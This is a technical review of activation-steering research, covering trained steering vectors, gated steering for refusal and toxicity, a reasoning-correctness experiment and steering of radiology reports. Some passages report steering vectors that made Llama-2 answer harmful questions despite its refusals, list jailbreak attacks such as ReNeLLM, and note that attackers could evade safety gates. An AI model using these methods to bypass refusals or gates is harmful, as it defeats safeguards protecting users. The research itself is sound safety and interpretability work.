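### What the loss rewards

Training a steering vector to make desired responses more likely requires only prompts and those responses. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) call the result a supervised steering vector in their benchmark paper, *AXBENCH*. The training loss has no term for unwanted responses, so if a wrong answer shares most of its tokens with the right one, training may make both more likely.

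Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), the method Cao and colleagues propose, uses both. Each training example is a question with one full response that shows the target behaviour and one that shows its opposite. The loss for one example is

L(v) = −log σ(dβ(r₊ − r₋))

where r₊ is the change that steering makes to the log-probability of the target response, r₋ is the same for the opposite response, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The number d is +1 or −1, drawn at random at each step, and the model runs with dv added. When d is −1, the method subtracts v and rewards the opposite response, so training also teaches −v to do the reverse.

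When v is zero, steering changes nothing, so both r terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, d is +1, and the vector has raised the log-probability of the target response by 6 and lowered that of its opposite by 4. The loss then drops to 0.31.

Llama-2-7b-chat gave no helpful answers to harmful questions, either on its own or with a CAA vector. With the BiPO vector, it answered 73% of them. As with the gold, the CAA vector failed because in nearly all the training examples, the model's continuation contradicted the answer the researchers had filled in. When an attacker had added text designed to defeat the model's refusals, the model answered 16% of the questions, and subtracting the BiPO vector reduced this to 0%.

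Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that BiPO holds the vector back by comparing each response with the unsteered model. Steering often aims at text the model would almost never write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the two responses with each other:

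Δ = β · log p(y₊)/|y₊| − log p(y₋)/|y₋|

where y₊ and y₋ are the steered and ordinary responses and |y| is the length of a response in tokens. Training minimises −log σ(Δ). The weight β is at least 1 and grows with the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities in the unsteered model, so unlikely targets get a stronger push.

For suppression, RePS doesn't simply subtract the vector. It removes whatever positive component the activation already has along w, the vector being trained:

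h′ = h − (max(0, h · w)/‖w‖²)w

This changes nothing where the activation has no positive component along w, just as switching off an inactive SAE feature has no effect. Both parts of the loss use the same w. The training data are 72 pairs of responses for each concept.

Wu, Yu and colleagues compared the objectives on AxBench, where a language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including a given concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a very low rating on any one lowers it sharply. All the rows below are for a single vector at a single layer.

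| How the vector was found | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Likelihood | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |

A steering vector's performance depends heavily on its training objective. Vectors trained with BiPO score about as low as averaged vectors, while those trained with plain likelihood score more than twice as high as averaged vectors in every setting. On the larger Gemma-3 models, RePS beat likelihood by much less (1.230 to 1.219 with 12 billion parameters, and 1.269 to 1.228 with 27 billion).

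I would be wary of applying this ranking to error correction. AxBench rewards bringing up an unrelated concept, which suits an objective that lets the model drift far from its usual output. A model that answers a medical question wrongly may already give the right answer a fair probability, and staying close to the original model then helps. The averaged vectors also came from the earlier AxBench experiments and did not get the same tuning as the trained ones. Other comparisons favour averaging. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) reports that *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) found that difference-in-means vectors outperformed other constructions.

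### One vector that detects and steers

Rank-one representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), from the AxBench paper, trains a single vector w both to detect a concept and to produce it. At token position i, the detection score is

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

During training, the method averages the k largest scores in the text and adds w multiplied by that average at every position. For example, if k is 2 and four tokens have scores of 0, 0.2, 3 and 5, the top two scores average 4, so the method adds 4w at all four positions.

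The loss combines the likelihood of the training response under this intervention with a penalty on the scores outside the top k (here, the 0.2). The likelihood term makes w useful for steering, and the penalty limits its response to most tokens. After training, the researcher adds w at a chosen strength, as with any other steering vector. AxBench provides 144 examples per concept, half of which contain the concept. It reports that ReFT-r1 was the only vector method in its comparison that was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning.

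In ReFT-r1, the same direction has to serve for reading and for writing, whereas an SAE feature has separate weights for the two jobs.

### From a vector to a piece of text

Optimisation can also search over input text. Akar begins with a difference-in-means vector that makes a model answer in German, built from German and English versions of the same questions and responses. A program then searches for a string of tokens that produces the same activations as the vector when placed after the user's prompt. The loss is the squared difference between the two sets of activations, summed over several token positions and four layers.

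Tokens are discrete, so the program can't adjust them by small amounts. Instead, it uses the gradient to list replacements for each token that are likely to lower the loss, tries a random sample of them, keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and repeats. The resulting text reproduced the German vector's effect almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. The search needs access to the model's activations, but the text can then be used without it.

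This suggests that some vectors put the model into a state that ordinary input can also reach. That is unsurprising for a behaviour like answering in German, since a user can just ask for it. The same result would be more informative for a correction that no known prompt produces.

### Layer, position and strength

Gradient descent sets the entries of v, but the researcher still chooses where to add the vector and how strongly. Cao and colleagues used layer 15 on Llama-2-7b-chat and layer 13 on Mistral-7B, the layers selected for CAA in a sweep, and added the vector at every token. Activation addition, an older method that uses a single pair of prompts, adds its vector only at the start of the text.

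Training with α = 1 also fixes the strength, because the length of v is learned. Many researchers still rescale the vector and choose the strength again on separate examples. For each concept, AxBench tries several strengths on five instructions and reports the result of the best one on five others. Wu, Yu and colleagues also searched over layers and training settings, with 72 runs for each combination of method and objective on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the larger ones. They gave each objective the same number of runs so that none would look better just because it had been tuned more.

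The choice of examples can matter as much as the objective. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, studied an edit that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made to the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which improved its mathematics by reducing looping. They showed that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation. Astra built the direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, which worked substantially better than building it from Qwen's own outputs. Wang and colleagues then kept the direction and trained only a second vector that sets the strength, which improved the result further.

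### ChainSearch: training a vector for correct answers

Steering a model to bring up a topic or express an attitude is easier than steering it to reason correctly. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues tried to steer a model towards correct reasoning on ChainSearch, an arithmetic task in which a program can check every step.

The model receives six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. It combines the numbers to reach the target, using each number at most once and producing only positive whole numbers. In one training example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The solution starts with 6 × 75 = 450, drops that attempt, then uses 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. A BACK token marks each return to an earlier state, and the example ends with the full expression, (10 × 50) − 75.

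Nwadike and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters from scratch, first on about 6.9 million exploratory searches and then on about 808,000 worked solutions. They put all problems with the same target in the same split to keep near-copies of training problems out of the test set. The model solved 71% of test problems, leaving many errors to correct.

They labelled each point in the model's working by whether the final answer turned out right and by whether the target was still reachable from the current numbers without going back. To illustrate the second label, they say that 425 is unreachable from 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, but 450 − 50/(3 − 10/10) = 425. Similar errors in the labels would make the reachability results less reliable, but would not affect the results for final answers.

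Three methods each produced a direction for each kind of token and each part of the model. The first used a probe's weights. The second, called CAA, took the difference between average activations on correct and incorrect examples. The third optimised a vector with the answer-likelihood loss and a small penalty on the vector's size. The training target was the model's own final expression if it was correct and a reference solution otherwise.

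The probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one, was above the 0.5 expected from guessing early in the model's working and reached about 0.94 by the end. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about whether the model would succeed.

Steering along the directions did not help. The most promising locations were attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. The counts below come from 256 test problems.

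| Direction | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 5 | 4 |
| Optimised vector | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

The optimised vector's net gain of two problems could easily be chance. If corrections and damage were equally likely, at least five of the eight changed answers would be corrections 36% of the time. Steering other parts of the model, changing the strength and reversing the direction gave no consistent improvement either. Attention heads chosen for how well they separated right from wrong answers did no better than random heads. Steering at more points in the working changed more answers, but mostly for the worse, and so did applying the optimised vector at its original length instead of rescaling it. The vectors did change the length of the model's working and how often it backtracked.

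The optimised vector's failure is the most interesting, because its loss directly rewarded the right answer. Nwadike and colleagues argue that if steering can improve accuracy by changing habits such as backtracking, training a vector for correctness should in theory find those changes. Their training set-up makes this difficult, because the loss measured the probability of the right expression after the model's original working, which stayed fixed. The vector could not lower the loss by making the model search differently. When the original search had failed, one fixed vector had to supply a solution that the working didn't contain and that was different for every problem.

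A fairer test would let the model write new reasoning with the vector in place and reward vectors that lead to correct answers. That would require reinforcement learning or something like it, and much more compute. The experiment is also too small to rule out modest gains, since each test covered 256 or 512 problems and the comparison of steering strengths used only 16 validation problems per setting. The experiment still gives good evidence against a large, easily found correctness direction in this model.

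### Why a trained vector need not stand for one concept

With a loss on outputs, any vector v that produces the desired outputs is acceptable, whatever it represents. In a space of several thousand dimensions, many different vectors may do so. The optimised vector could combine several concepts, rely on a coincidental pattern in the training examples, or push the activation to values that never occur without steering.

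In ChainSearch, Nwadike and colleagues measured how much of each optimised vector lay in the plane spanned by the probe and CAA directions. In the residual stream, the overlap was close to that of a random vector, and only some attention heads showed substantial overlap.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used four steering methods to build vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, then decomposed the vectors with SAEs. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This shows that steering vectors and SAE features rarely match, but it doesn't show which of them fails to capture the concept. The decomposition may be unreliable, because SAEs learn to decompose activations and a steering vector isn't an activation.

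The linear representation hypothesis, applied to steering, predicts that moving further along a concept's direction should give more of that concept, and that adding two directions should give both concepts together. In experiments from November 2026, Hewitt tested this link between directions and concepts by training vectors that violate each prediction.

In one experiment, a single direction steers for four different tasks, each at its own strength. At one strength, for example, the vector makes responses negative in tone and does not produce the other three behaviours. A vector like this can be trained by adding together four losses, one for each strength. This is possible because later layers respond to the altered activation as a whole, so increasing the strength need not produce more of the same behaviour. In another experiment, described in the previous section, the sum of two working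 vectors steers for an unrelated task.

These results show that a vector's success at one strength doesn't establish what its direction means. Someone who tested Hewitt's first vector only at the strength that produces a negative tone could reasonably call it a negativity direction, but that label would be wrong at three other strengths. A developer also can't assume that two corrections tested separately will still work when added together.

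One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt built them to misbehave, and that a vector computed from real activations might be tied more closely to the concepts the model uses. Hewitt rejects this distinction, arguing that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving quality. Hewitt thinks anyone who relies on naturalness should define it and show that the definition excludes these vectors. I think this is fair, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary training or averaging produces such vectors.

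The experiments also do not rule out the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, as Hewitt acknowledges. Some directions may behave linearly over a useful range, and additive steering and linear probes still work in many cases. For example, Cao and colleagues added their power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors, and both effects persisted. On a scale from 1 to 4, power-seeking rose from 1.67 without steering to 2.38 with its own vector and 2.67 with the sum. Wealth-seeking rose from 1.46 without steering to 1.89 with its own vector and 2.30 with the sum. However, the two traits are closely related, which makes this an easy case for addition.

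The training objective can also reduce the risk that a vector's effect changes with its strength. BiPO trains at only two strengths, +1 and −1, so the effect at other strengths is extrapolated. RePS draws the strength at random from a set of positive values during training, so it rewards the same behaviour at all of them. Hewitt's vector had to produce a different behaviour at each strength, and gradient descent found a vector that did.

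## Can a correction be confined to the inputs that need it?

Gating can narrow either kind of steering, whether the vector comes from a feature dictionary or from gradient descent. It multiplies the usual push by a second factor that depends on the input:

h′ = h + α · g(h) · v

Here g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the activation h. At 0 the model runs normally, and at 1 it receives the full push.

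Computing g(h) takes a detector, which turns the activation into a score, and usually a threshold, which turns the score into a yes or no. A lower threshold catches more failures but also leads to steering on more inputs that were fine. The detector can be a probe, which needs little extra computation because it reuses the model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes proposals to detect misuse this way instead of having another language model read the whole text.

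*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) steers a small Qwen model towards declining to answer mathematics problems that have no solution. Without a gate, the steered model also declined many problems it could otherwise solve. A gate that applied steering only at tokens where a probe's output exceeded 0.5 greatly reduced these needless refusals and kept much of the intended effect.

### Conditional activation steering

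Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced this idea in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* to make a model refuse harmful requests without refusing everything else. Their method, CAST, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector for refusal. The condition vector c is used only to recognise harmful prompts and is never added to the model's activations.

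The vector c was built from 4,050 generated harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one. Activations were averaged over each prompt's tokens, and c is the direction along which these averages varied most. The method scores a new prompt by comparing h with its projection onto c. In the basic version, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between h and c. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and whether high or low scores count as harmful. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the search picked layer 7 and counted scores below 0.048 as harmful. Once a prompt meets the condition, the method adds v at every later step.

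Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build it.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

A developer can also combine conditions, for example by making the model refuse prompts that match the condition for either hate speech or legal advice. Reversing a condition's comparison makes the model refuse everything except one topic. This worked better when the permitted topic was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, because hate speech is more distinct from the other topics.

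### Finer gates

Later methods replaced the on-off switch. DSAS multiplies the steering vector by a probe's output, so it steers less when the probe is unsure. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) gates each entry of the activation separately. It steers an entry only if the entry's values reliably differ between, for example, toxic and harmless text, and its current value is more typical of toxic text. If an entry averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with the same spread in both, the method steers it only when its value is above 1.

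The comparison used the steering strength that reduced toxicity most while keeping the loss of fluency and knowledge within fixed limits. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with DSAS plus the new gates. Adding the gates helped less on Qwen-3 1.7B, where 4.06% were toxic with DSAS alone and 2.32% with both.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that weakens or disables steering when a prompt is unusually far from the examples used to derive the steering direction. The gate measures how close the prompt's activation is to those examples and compares this closeness with that of other relevant prompts. Without this check, an arithmetic problem could be steered because it happens to lie on the "untruthful" side of the direction, even though it looks nothing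 like the examples.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a matrix that turns each activation into a steering vector. The matrix must produce a vector close to zero for ordinary inputs, so the method has no separate switch for turning steering on and off.

### What false alarms cost

A detector that looks accurate can still trigger most of its interventions on inputs that don't need them. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and a detector flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the other inputs. It then triggers interventions on 80 failures and 90 inputs that were fine, so only 47% of the 170 interventions were needed.

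The same detector looks much better or worse as failures become more or less common.

| Share of inputs that fail | Steered failures per 1,000 inputs | Steered inputs that were fine | Share of interventions that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Researchers often tune gates on balanced data. CAST sets its threshold using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Fereidouni and colleagues' gate assumes that toxic and harmless text are equally likely, and they note that a developer who expects mostly harmless text could make it intervene less readily.

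Whether the gate is good enough depends on what the intervention does once it is on. If the detector catches a share r of the failures and fires on a share f of the other inputs, accuracy changes by

erc − (1 − e)fd

where e, c and d are the error, correction and damage rates from the first section. Suppose steering corrects half the failures it reaches and breaks a fifth of the right answers. With failures in 10% of inputs, steering all 1,000 would correct 50 answers and damage 180. With the gate, it corrects 40 and damages 18, so a large loss becomes a modest gain. With failures in 1% of inputs, the gated version corrects 4 and damages about 20.

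The calculation assumes that c and d stay the same on the inputs the detector selects. The heavy damage on the inputs selected by Li and Li's detector on Phi-3.5-mini suggests that this assumption may be wrong. A detector may pick out the right answers that the model was least sure of.

### FineSteer: a different vector for each question

A gate controls when to steer, but every selected input may still get the same vector. If a model gives false answers for different reasons, one vector may not correct them all. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a method that builds a new vector for each question.

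The gate is built from activations on questions known to need steering. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which these activations vary most. To score a new question, the average of these activations is subtracted from the new question's activation. The score is the fraction of the difference's squared length that lies along those directions. If the difference is (3, 4) and only the first axis is among the chosen directions, the score is 9/25, or 0.36. The threshold can be set using only questions known to need steering. In the main experiments, however, Weng and colleagues also trained the gate on ordinary questions and used it to adjust the strength of the steering instead of only switching it on or off.

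They build the vector in four steps:

1. For each training question, subtract the activation with an undesired answer from the activation with a preferred one.
2. Group similar differences into clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a fixed steering vector, which they call an expert.
3. For a new question, compare its activation with every expert and turn the similarities into weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum of the experts is the main part of the steering vector.
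4. Add a small correction, which a neural network predicts along 10 to 15 further directions.

Training adjusts the comparison and the small network until the combined vector for each training question is close to the difference computed for that question in step 1. It does not measure whether the vector improves the answer, so FineSteer is closer to a flexible version of averaging than to a vector optimised on outputs.

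Weng and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On each task they compared it with six other methods. The method raised Llama-3-8B's share of truthful answers from 45.5% to 62.4%, while the best method that used one fixed vector on every question reached 50.4%.

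The always-on BiPO vector blocked 99.0% of jailbreak attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, slightly more than FineSteer's 98.1%. But it cut accuracy on GSM8K from 87% to 16%, while FineSteer scored 89%. The comparison doesn't include a BiPO vector controlled by FineSteer's gate, so the gate alone could explain most of FineSteer's advantage.

Their ablation, which removes one part at a time, supports the same conclusion. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B. ReNeLLM is an attack that disguises a harmful request as a harmless task.

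| Version | Truthful answers (%) | ReNeLLM attacks blocked (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.4 | 4 | 97 |
| Gate with one fixed vector | 50.9 | 88 | 94 |
| Varying vectors without a gate | 54.8 | 97 | 34 |
| Both | 54.3 | 97 | 95 |

The gate provides nearly all the protection of mathematical ability. One fixed vector gives most of the benefit against the attack, blocking 88% of attempts compared with 97% for the full method. Varying the vector matters more for truthfulness, where the fixed vector added 10 truthful answers on the 409 test questions and the full method added 24. These numbers are small, and the fixed-vector version drops both the experts and the small network, so the experiment can't show how much having several experts contributes.

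The gate also had some easy cases, since a grade-school arithmetic problem looks very different from a jailbreak. XSTest is a better check because its safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. The share of safe XSTest prompts answered fell only from 96.4% to 96.0%. Weng and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately write harmful prompts that score below the threshold.

### Several categories in one prompt

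A single request can be harmful in more than one way. For example, asking how to steal someone's identity using their name, email address and phone number involves both privacy and fraud. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling such requests with CAM-Steer, which has one direction for each of seven categories of harm.

The direction for category k is the difference between two average activations, taken at the last token of each prompt. It points from the average over 200 unsafe prompts from that category to the average over 200 safe prompts. The two averages, scaled to length 1, also serve as reference points uₖ (unsafe) and sₖ (safe).

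When a new prompt arrives, the method scales its activation to length 1, calls the result z, and computes a margin for each category:

mₖ = z · uₖ − z · sₖ

The margin is larger when the prompt is closer to the unsafe reference point. The method uses separate calibration prompts to convert the margin into a weight wₖ. The weight is 0 up to the 95th percentile of margins for safe prompts, then rises linearly to 1 at the median margin for unsafe prompts. If those two values are 0.02 and 0.12, a margin of 0.10 gives a weight of 0.8.

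The method then removes from each category's direction whatever part lies along z, rescales what is left to length 1, and adds the directions together according to their weights. Instead of adding the result to the activation, it rotates the activation towards it, which leaves the activation's length unchanged. Each category has its own maximum angle, and the rotation is

angle = (largest weight) × (weighted average of the maximum angles)

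On Llama-3.1-8B, the maximum rotation is 22.5° for privacy and 37.5° for financial crime. If a prompt has weights of 0.8 and 0.4 on these and 0 on the rest, the weighted average is 27.5° and the rotation is 22°. If every weight is 0, the method changes nothing, so the weights also act as the gate. The method applies the rotation once, in one layer, at the last token of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues compared CAM-Steer with nine other steering methods on 1,400 harmful prompts. CAM-Steer had the highest average on all three models, although on Gemma-2-9B it led the next best method by only 97.5% to 97.3%. They also tested versions with less detail about categories. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each version blocked.

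| Version | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.4 | 72.4 | 94.4 |
| One shared detector and one shared direction | 88.0 | 87.9 | 96.2 |
| Seven detectors, all directions weighted equally | 91.9 | 90.1 | 96.2 |
| Seven detectors, only the top category's direction | 93.1 | 90.6 | 97.3 |
| Full method | 93.8 | 92.7 | 97.5 |

With one shared detector and one shared direction, the method scores 5.8 points lower on Qwen, 4.8 lower on Llama and 1.3 lower on Gemma. The shared version keeps about three quarters of the full method's gain on Llama but only about a fifth on Qwen.

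This comparison changes both the detector and the direction. The equal-weight version helps separate their effects because it keeps the seven detectors but steers every selected prompt in nearly the same direction. It loses only 1.9 points on Qwen, so most of the 5.8-point loss there probably comes from the poorer detector and the strength it sets. Equal weighting accounts for a little over half the loss on Llama and all of it on Gemma. Using several directions helps by only 1.3 to 2.6 points, and using just the top category's direction recovers some of that.

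Combining directions should help most on prompts with several kinds of harm, but the ablation scores are averages over the general test set. On 628 prompts with two to five harm categories each, CAM-Steer blocked 87.7% on Llama and a single ungated CAA vector blocked 86.0%, or 11 fewer prompts. The difference was larger on safe XSTest prompts, where the CAA vector lowered the score from 94.5% to 85.0%, while CAM-Steer scored 96.0%.

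On six tests of ordinary ability, the gate wrongly fired on none of the inputs for Qwen, 3.8% for Llama and 16.2% for Gemma. Gemma's scores did not fall, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the weak steering applied to most of the inputs that triggered the gate.

Rankings from different papers don't combine well. In Weng and colleagues' experiments with seven kinds of jailbreak attack, AlphaSteer raised the share of attacks blocked on Qwen2.5-7B from 21% to 97%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with six of those kinds, it lowered the share on Qwen3-8B from 76% to 62%. The experiments differed in model, starting point and set-up, and such differences can make a baseline look strong or useless.

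### When the gate does all the work

The main objection to results from gated steering is that a perfect gate can make a crude intervention look precise. Such a gate applies steering only to inputs the model gets wrong, so even a destructive vector can't damage answers the model already gets right. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) report in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* that one vector had no side effects behind a perfect gate, but when they removed the gate, it cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on questions the model had handled well.

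A gate can solve the whole task when every failure has the same remedy. A model that should refuse harmful requests needs only to recognise them, because one stock refusal works for all of them. Similarly, if a model's only errors on a yes-or-no test are wrong yeses, detecting an error is enough to correct it. Most of the evidence for gating comes from refusal, so we can infer little from it about errors that need a different answer each time. For those errors, the vector has to help the model find the right answer, and the detector may also be weak, as Liu's probe for medical reasoning errors was.

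A fair test therefore has to evaluate the detector and the intervention separately. For the detector, it should measure the share of failures caught and the false-alarm rate, including on inputs that closely resemble failures, and estimate the consequences at the failure rate expected in use. For the intervention, it should measure corrections and damage without the gate, and also test a plain averaged vector or a stock reply behind the same gate. It should also compare the gate with one that opens at random equally often, because steering fewer inputs usually does less damage, whichever inputs are spared.

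Selective steering may not help, even with a fairly good detector. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers reasoning models to skip needless checks of their own work. This shortens their answers but lowers accuracy by 3 to 7 points on competition mathematics, where some of the checks are needed. A probe predicted whether a useful check was about to start, with an AUROC of 0.84. Yet neither of the two selective versions Vitenko tested gave a better trade-off between accuracy and length than steering at every paragraph break.

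## Which specific failures has steering corrected?

The chest X-ray study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, discussed earlier, is the most detailed attempt to correct separate kinds of error with SAE features. Steering made the reports more complete, but on the main test set it also increased the total number of errors.

### Omissions in chest X-ray reports

The study covers three models that write reports from images: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. Developers had already tuned CheXOne for this task with reinforcement learning. GREEN, which is also a language model, counts both the errors and the findings that match the radiologist's report.

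To shortlist features, the researchers ranked reports by number of errors and compared average feature values in the worst quarter with those in the best. In each of four layers, they kept the 500 or so features with the largest gaps. In the ablation test, they then measured each feature's effect on the four types of error over only 100 reports.

The same feature could reduce one type of error and increase another. Feature 1925 in layer 16 of RadVLM is active on incidental findings such as old rib fractures. Switching it off made the model miss 37 more findings across the 100 reports but put 8 fewer in the wrong place. For 80 of the 500 features tested in that layer, switching the feature off reduced false findings but increased missed ones.

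Some of the screening results are suspiciously one-sided. In layer 24, switching off 494 of the 500 features increased false findings. In layer 16, switching off 450 of them reduced wrong severities, while only 14 had the opposite effect. Each test compares new reports with the same 100 unsteered reports. If those contained unusually few false findings, switching off almost any feature would seem to add some, regardless of what it represents.

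For the final edit, the researchers merged the features for all four error types into one list to suppress and one to boost. At full strength, the edit would set the suppressed features to zero and double the boosted ones, but the researchers scaled it by a strength chosen on 200 validation reports. The best strength for RadVLM was 0.2, so the edit removed only a fifth of each suppressed feature's contribution. The other two models used 0.5.

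The table gives scores before and after steering on the test set from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of X-rays and reports. RadGraph compares the anatomical and clinical statements in the two reports, and CheXbert compares 14 labels for conditions and devices. The composite weights GREEN at 40%, RadGraph at 30%, CheXbert at 20% and a text-similarity score at 10%.

| Model | GREEN | RadGraph | CheXbert | Composite | Relative gain in composite |
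|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7 → 28.8 | 18.6 → 21.0 | 47.7 → 50.3 | 31.5 → 33.2 | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5 → 31.4 | 16.8 → 19.4 | 53.3 → 52.6 | 33.3 → 35.7 | 7.2% |
| CheXOne | 22.3 → 24.9 | 18.9 → 20.2 | 35.5 → 38.7 | 25.0 → 29.2 | 17.0% |

The GREEN gains are statistically significant for all three models. However, the reported 17.0% gain in CheXOne's combined score looks too high. Applying the stated weights to its four component scores gives a rise from 26.6 to 29.2, or about 10%.

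### Fewer omissions, more inventions

The error counts for RadVLM in the table lead to a different conclusion. The table also includes IU-Xray, a separate public collection on which the researchers kept the same features and steering strength. Each test set has about 3,300 cases.

| Error type | MIMIC-CXR | Change | IU-Xray | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | 7,888 → 7,234 | −654 | 6,498 → 5,648 | −850 |
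| False finding | 5,305 → 6,417 | +1,112 | 2,140 → 2,363 | +223 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 → 1,208 | +168 | 203 → 279 | +76 |
| Wrong severity | 881 → 953 | +72 | 310 → 245 | −65 |
| Errors about earlier scans | 265 → 202 | −63 | 414 → 317 | −97 |
| Total | 15,379 → 16,014 | +635 | 9,565 → 8,852 | −713 |

On MIMIC-CXR, steering added 1.7 false findings for every missed finding it removed. GREEN still improved because of how it combines the counts:

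GREEN = M / (M + E)

where M is the number of matched findings and E is the number of errors. Suppose a report matches 2 findings, misses 3 and invents 1. It scores 2/6, or 0.33. If steering recovers one missed finding but invents two more, the report has 3 matches and 5 errors. Its score rises to 3/8, or 0.38, although it now contains more errors than before. A recovered finding counts twice, once as a new match and once as a removed error, while an invented finding only adds an error.

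Nooralahzadeh and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that the other clinical scores also rose, and that missing a collapsed lung is worse than adding a redundant remark about a normal heart. The rise in the other scores is weaker evidence than it seems. They explain in their appendix that RadGraph and RadCliQ, another score they use, also favour recovering findings over avoiding extra ones, so the scores can't confirm each other. Their second point is reasonable, but the error counts don't show which findings the model recovered and which it invented.

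They interpret most of the extra false findings as stock phrases repeated in longer reports, not dangerous fabrications, but at least one of their examples is more serious. For an IU-Xray patient with a catheter and an otherwise normal scan, the unsteered report was fully correct. The steered report added fluid around the lung and a partly collapsed lung, and the GREEN score fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

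This falls well short of category-specific correction. The screening measured each category separately, but the edit applied one merged list of features to every report at every token. The merging rule can even work against a category, because a feature that qualifies for both lists goes on the suppress list. Feature 1925 ranks in the top three of its layer both for boosting (to prevent omissions) and for suppression (to prevent wrong locations), so the rule can weaken the feature whose removal caused the most omissions in that layer. To demonstrate category-specific correction, the researchers would have to steer with only the features for one error type and show that errors of that type fell while the others did not change.

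### What carried over to other data and other models

On IU-Xray, RadVLM's GREEN score rose from 49.7 to 53.6, a relative gain of 7.7%, and total errors fell. The chosen features therefore also helped on a collection other than the one they came from. But the CheXbert score fell from 49.2 to 47.0, and wrong locations rose by more than a third. Steering makes reports fuller, and it may have helped more on IU-Xray because missed findings made up 68% of the unsteered model's errors there, compared with 51% on MIMIC-CXR.

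Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also conclude that the three models largely share helpful features, while harmful ones are specific to each model. Boosted features had an overlap of 0.65 to 0.75 between pairs of models, and suppressed features 0.41 to 0.58. They suggest that all three models have learned the same useful patterns, such as working through the anatomy in order, but different stock phrases that lead to errors.

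These numbers compare how each model's top 100 features divide among the four error types, not the features themselves, which have no common numbering across models. If 40% of the boosted features in both models mainly prevent omissions, that counts as overlap, even if the features respond to entirely different text. The confidence intervals for boosted and suppressed features also overlap for RadVLM and CheXOne (0.56–0.94 and 0.45–0.71), although the paper states that they never do. The pattern may be real, but it doesn't mean that a developer can move a helpful feature from one model to another.

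The main gap is that the study compares the steered models with unsteered ones but leaves comparisons with other inference-time methods to future work. A prompt asking for every abnormality, or a single averaged vector separating full reports from sparse ones, might also reduce omissions while increasing invented findings. Steering needs less compute than reinforcement learning, about 27 GPU-hours per model compared with roughly 350, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that training usually brings larger gains.

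### Endless repetition in a small reasoning model

Repetition is easier to count than a missed finding, and removing it has produced much larger gains. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, in its thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering. With the paper's settings, 93% of the model's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, hit the limit of 32,768 tokens.

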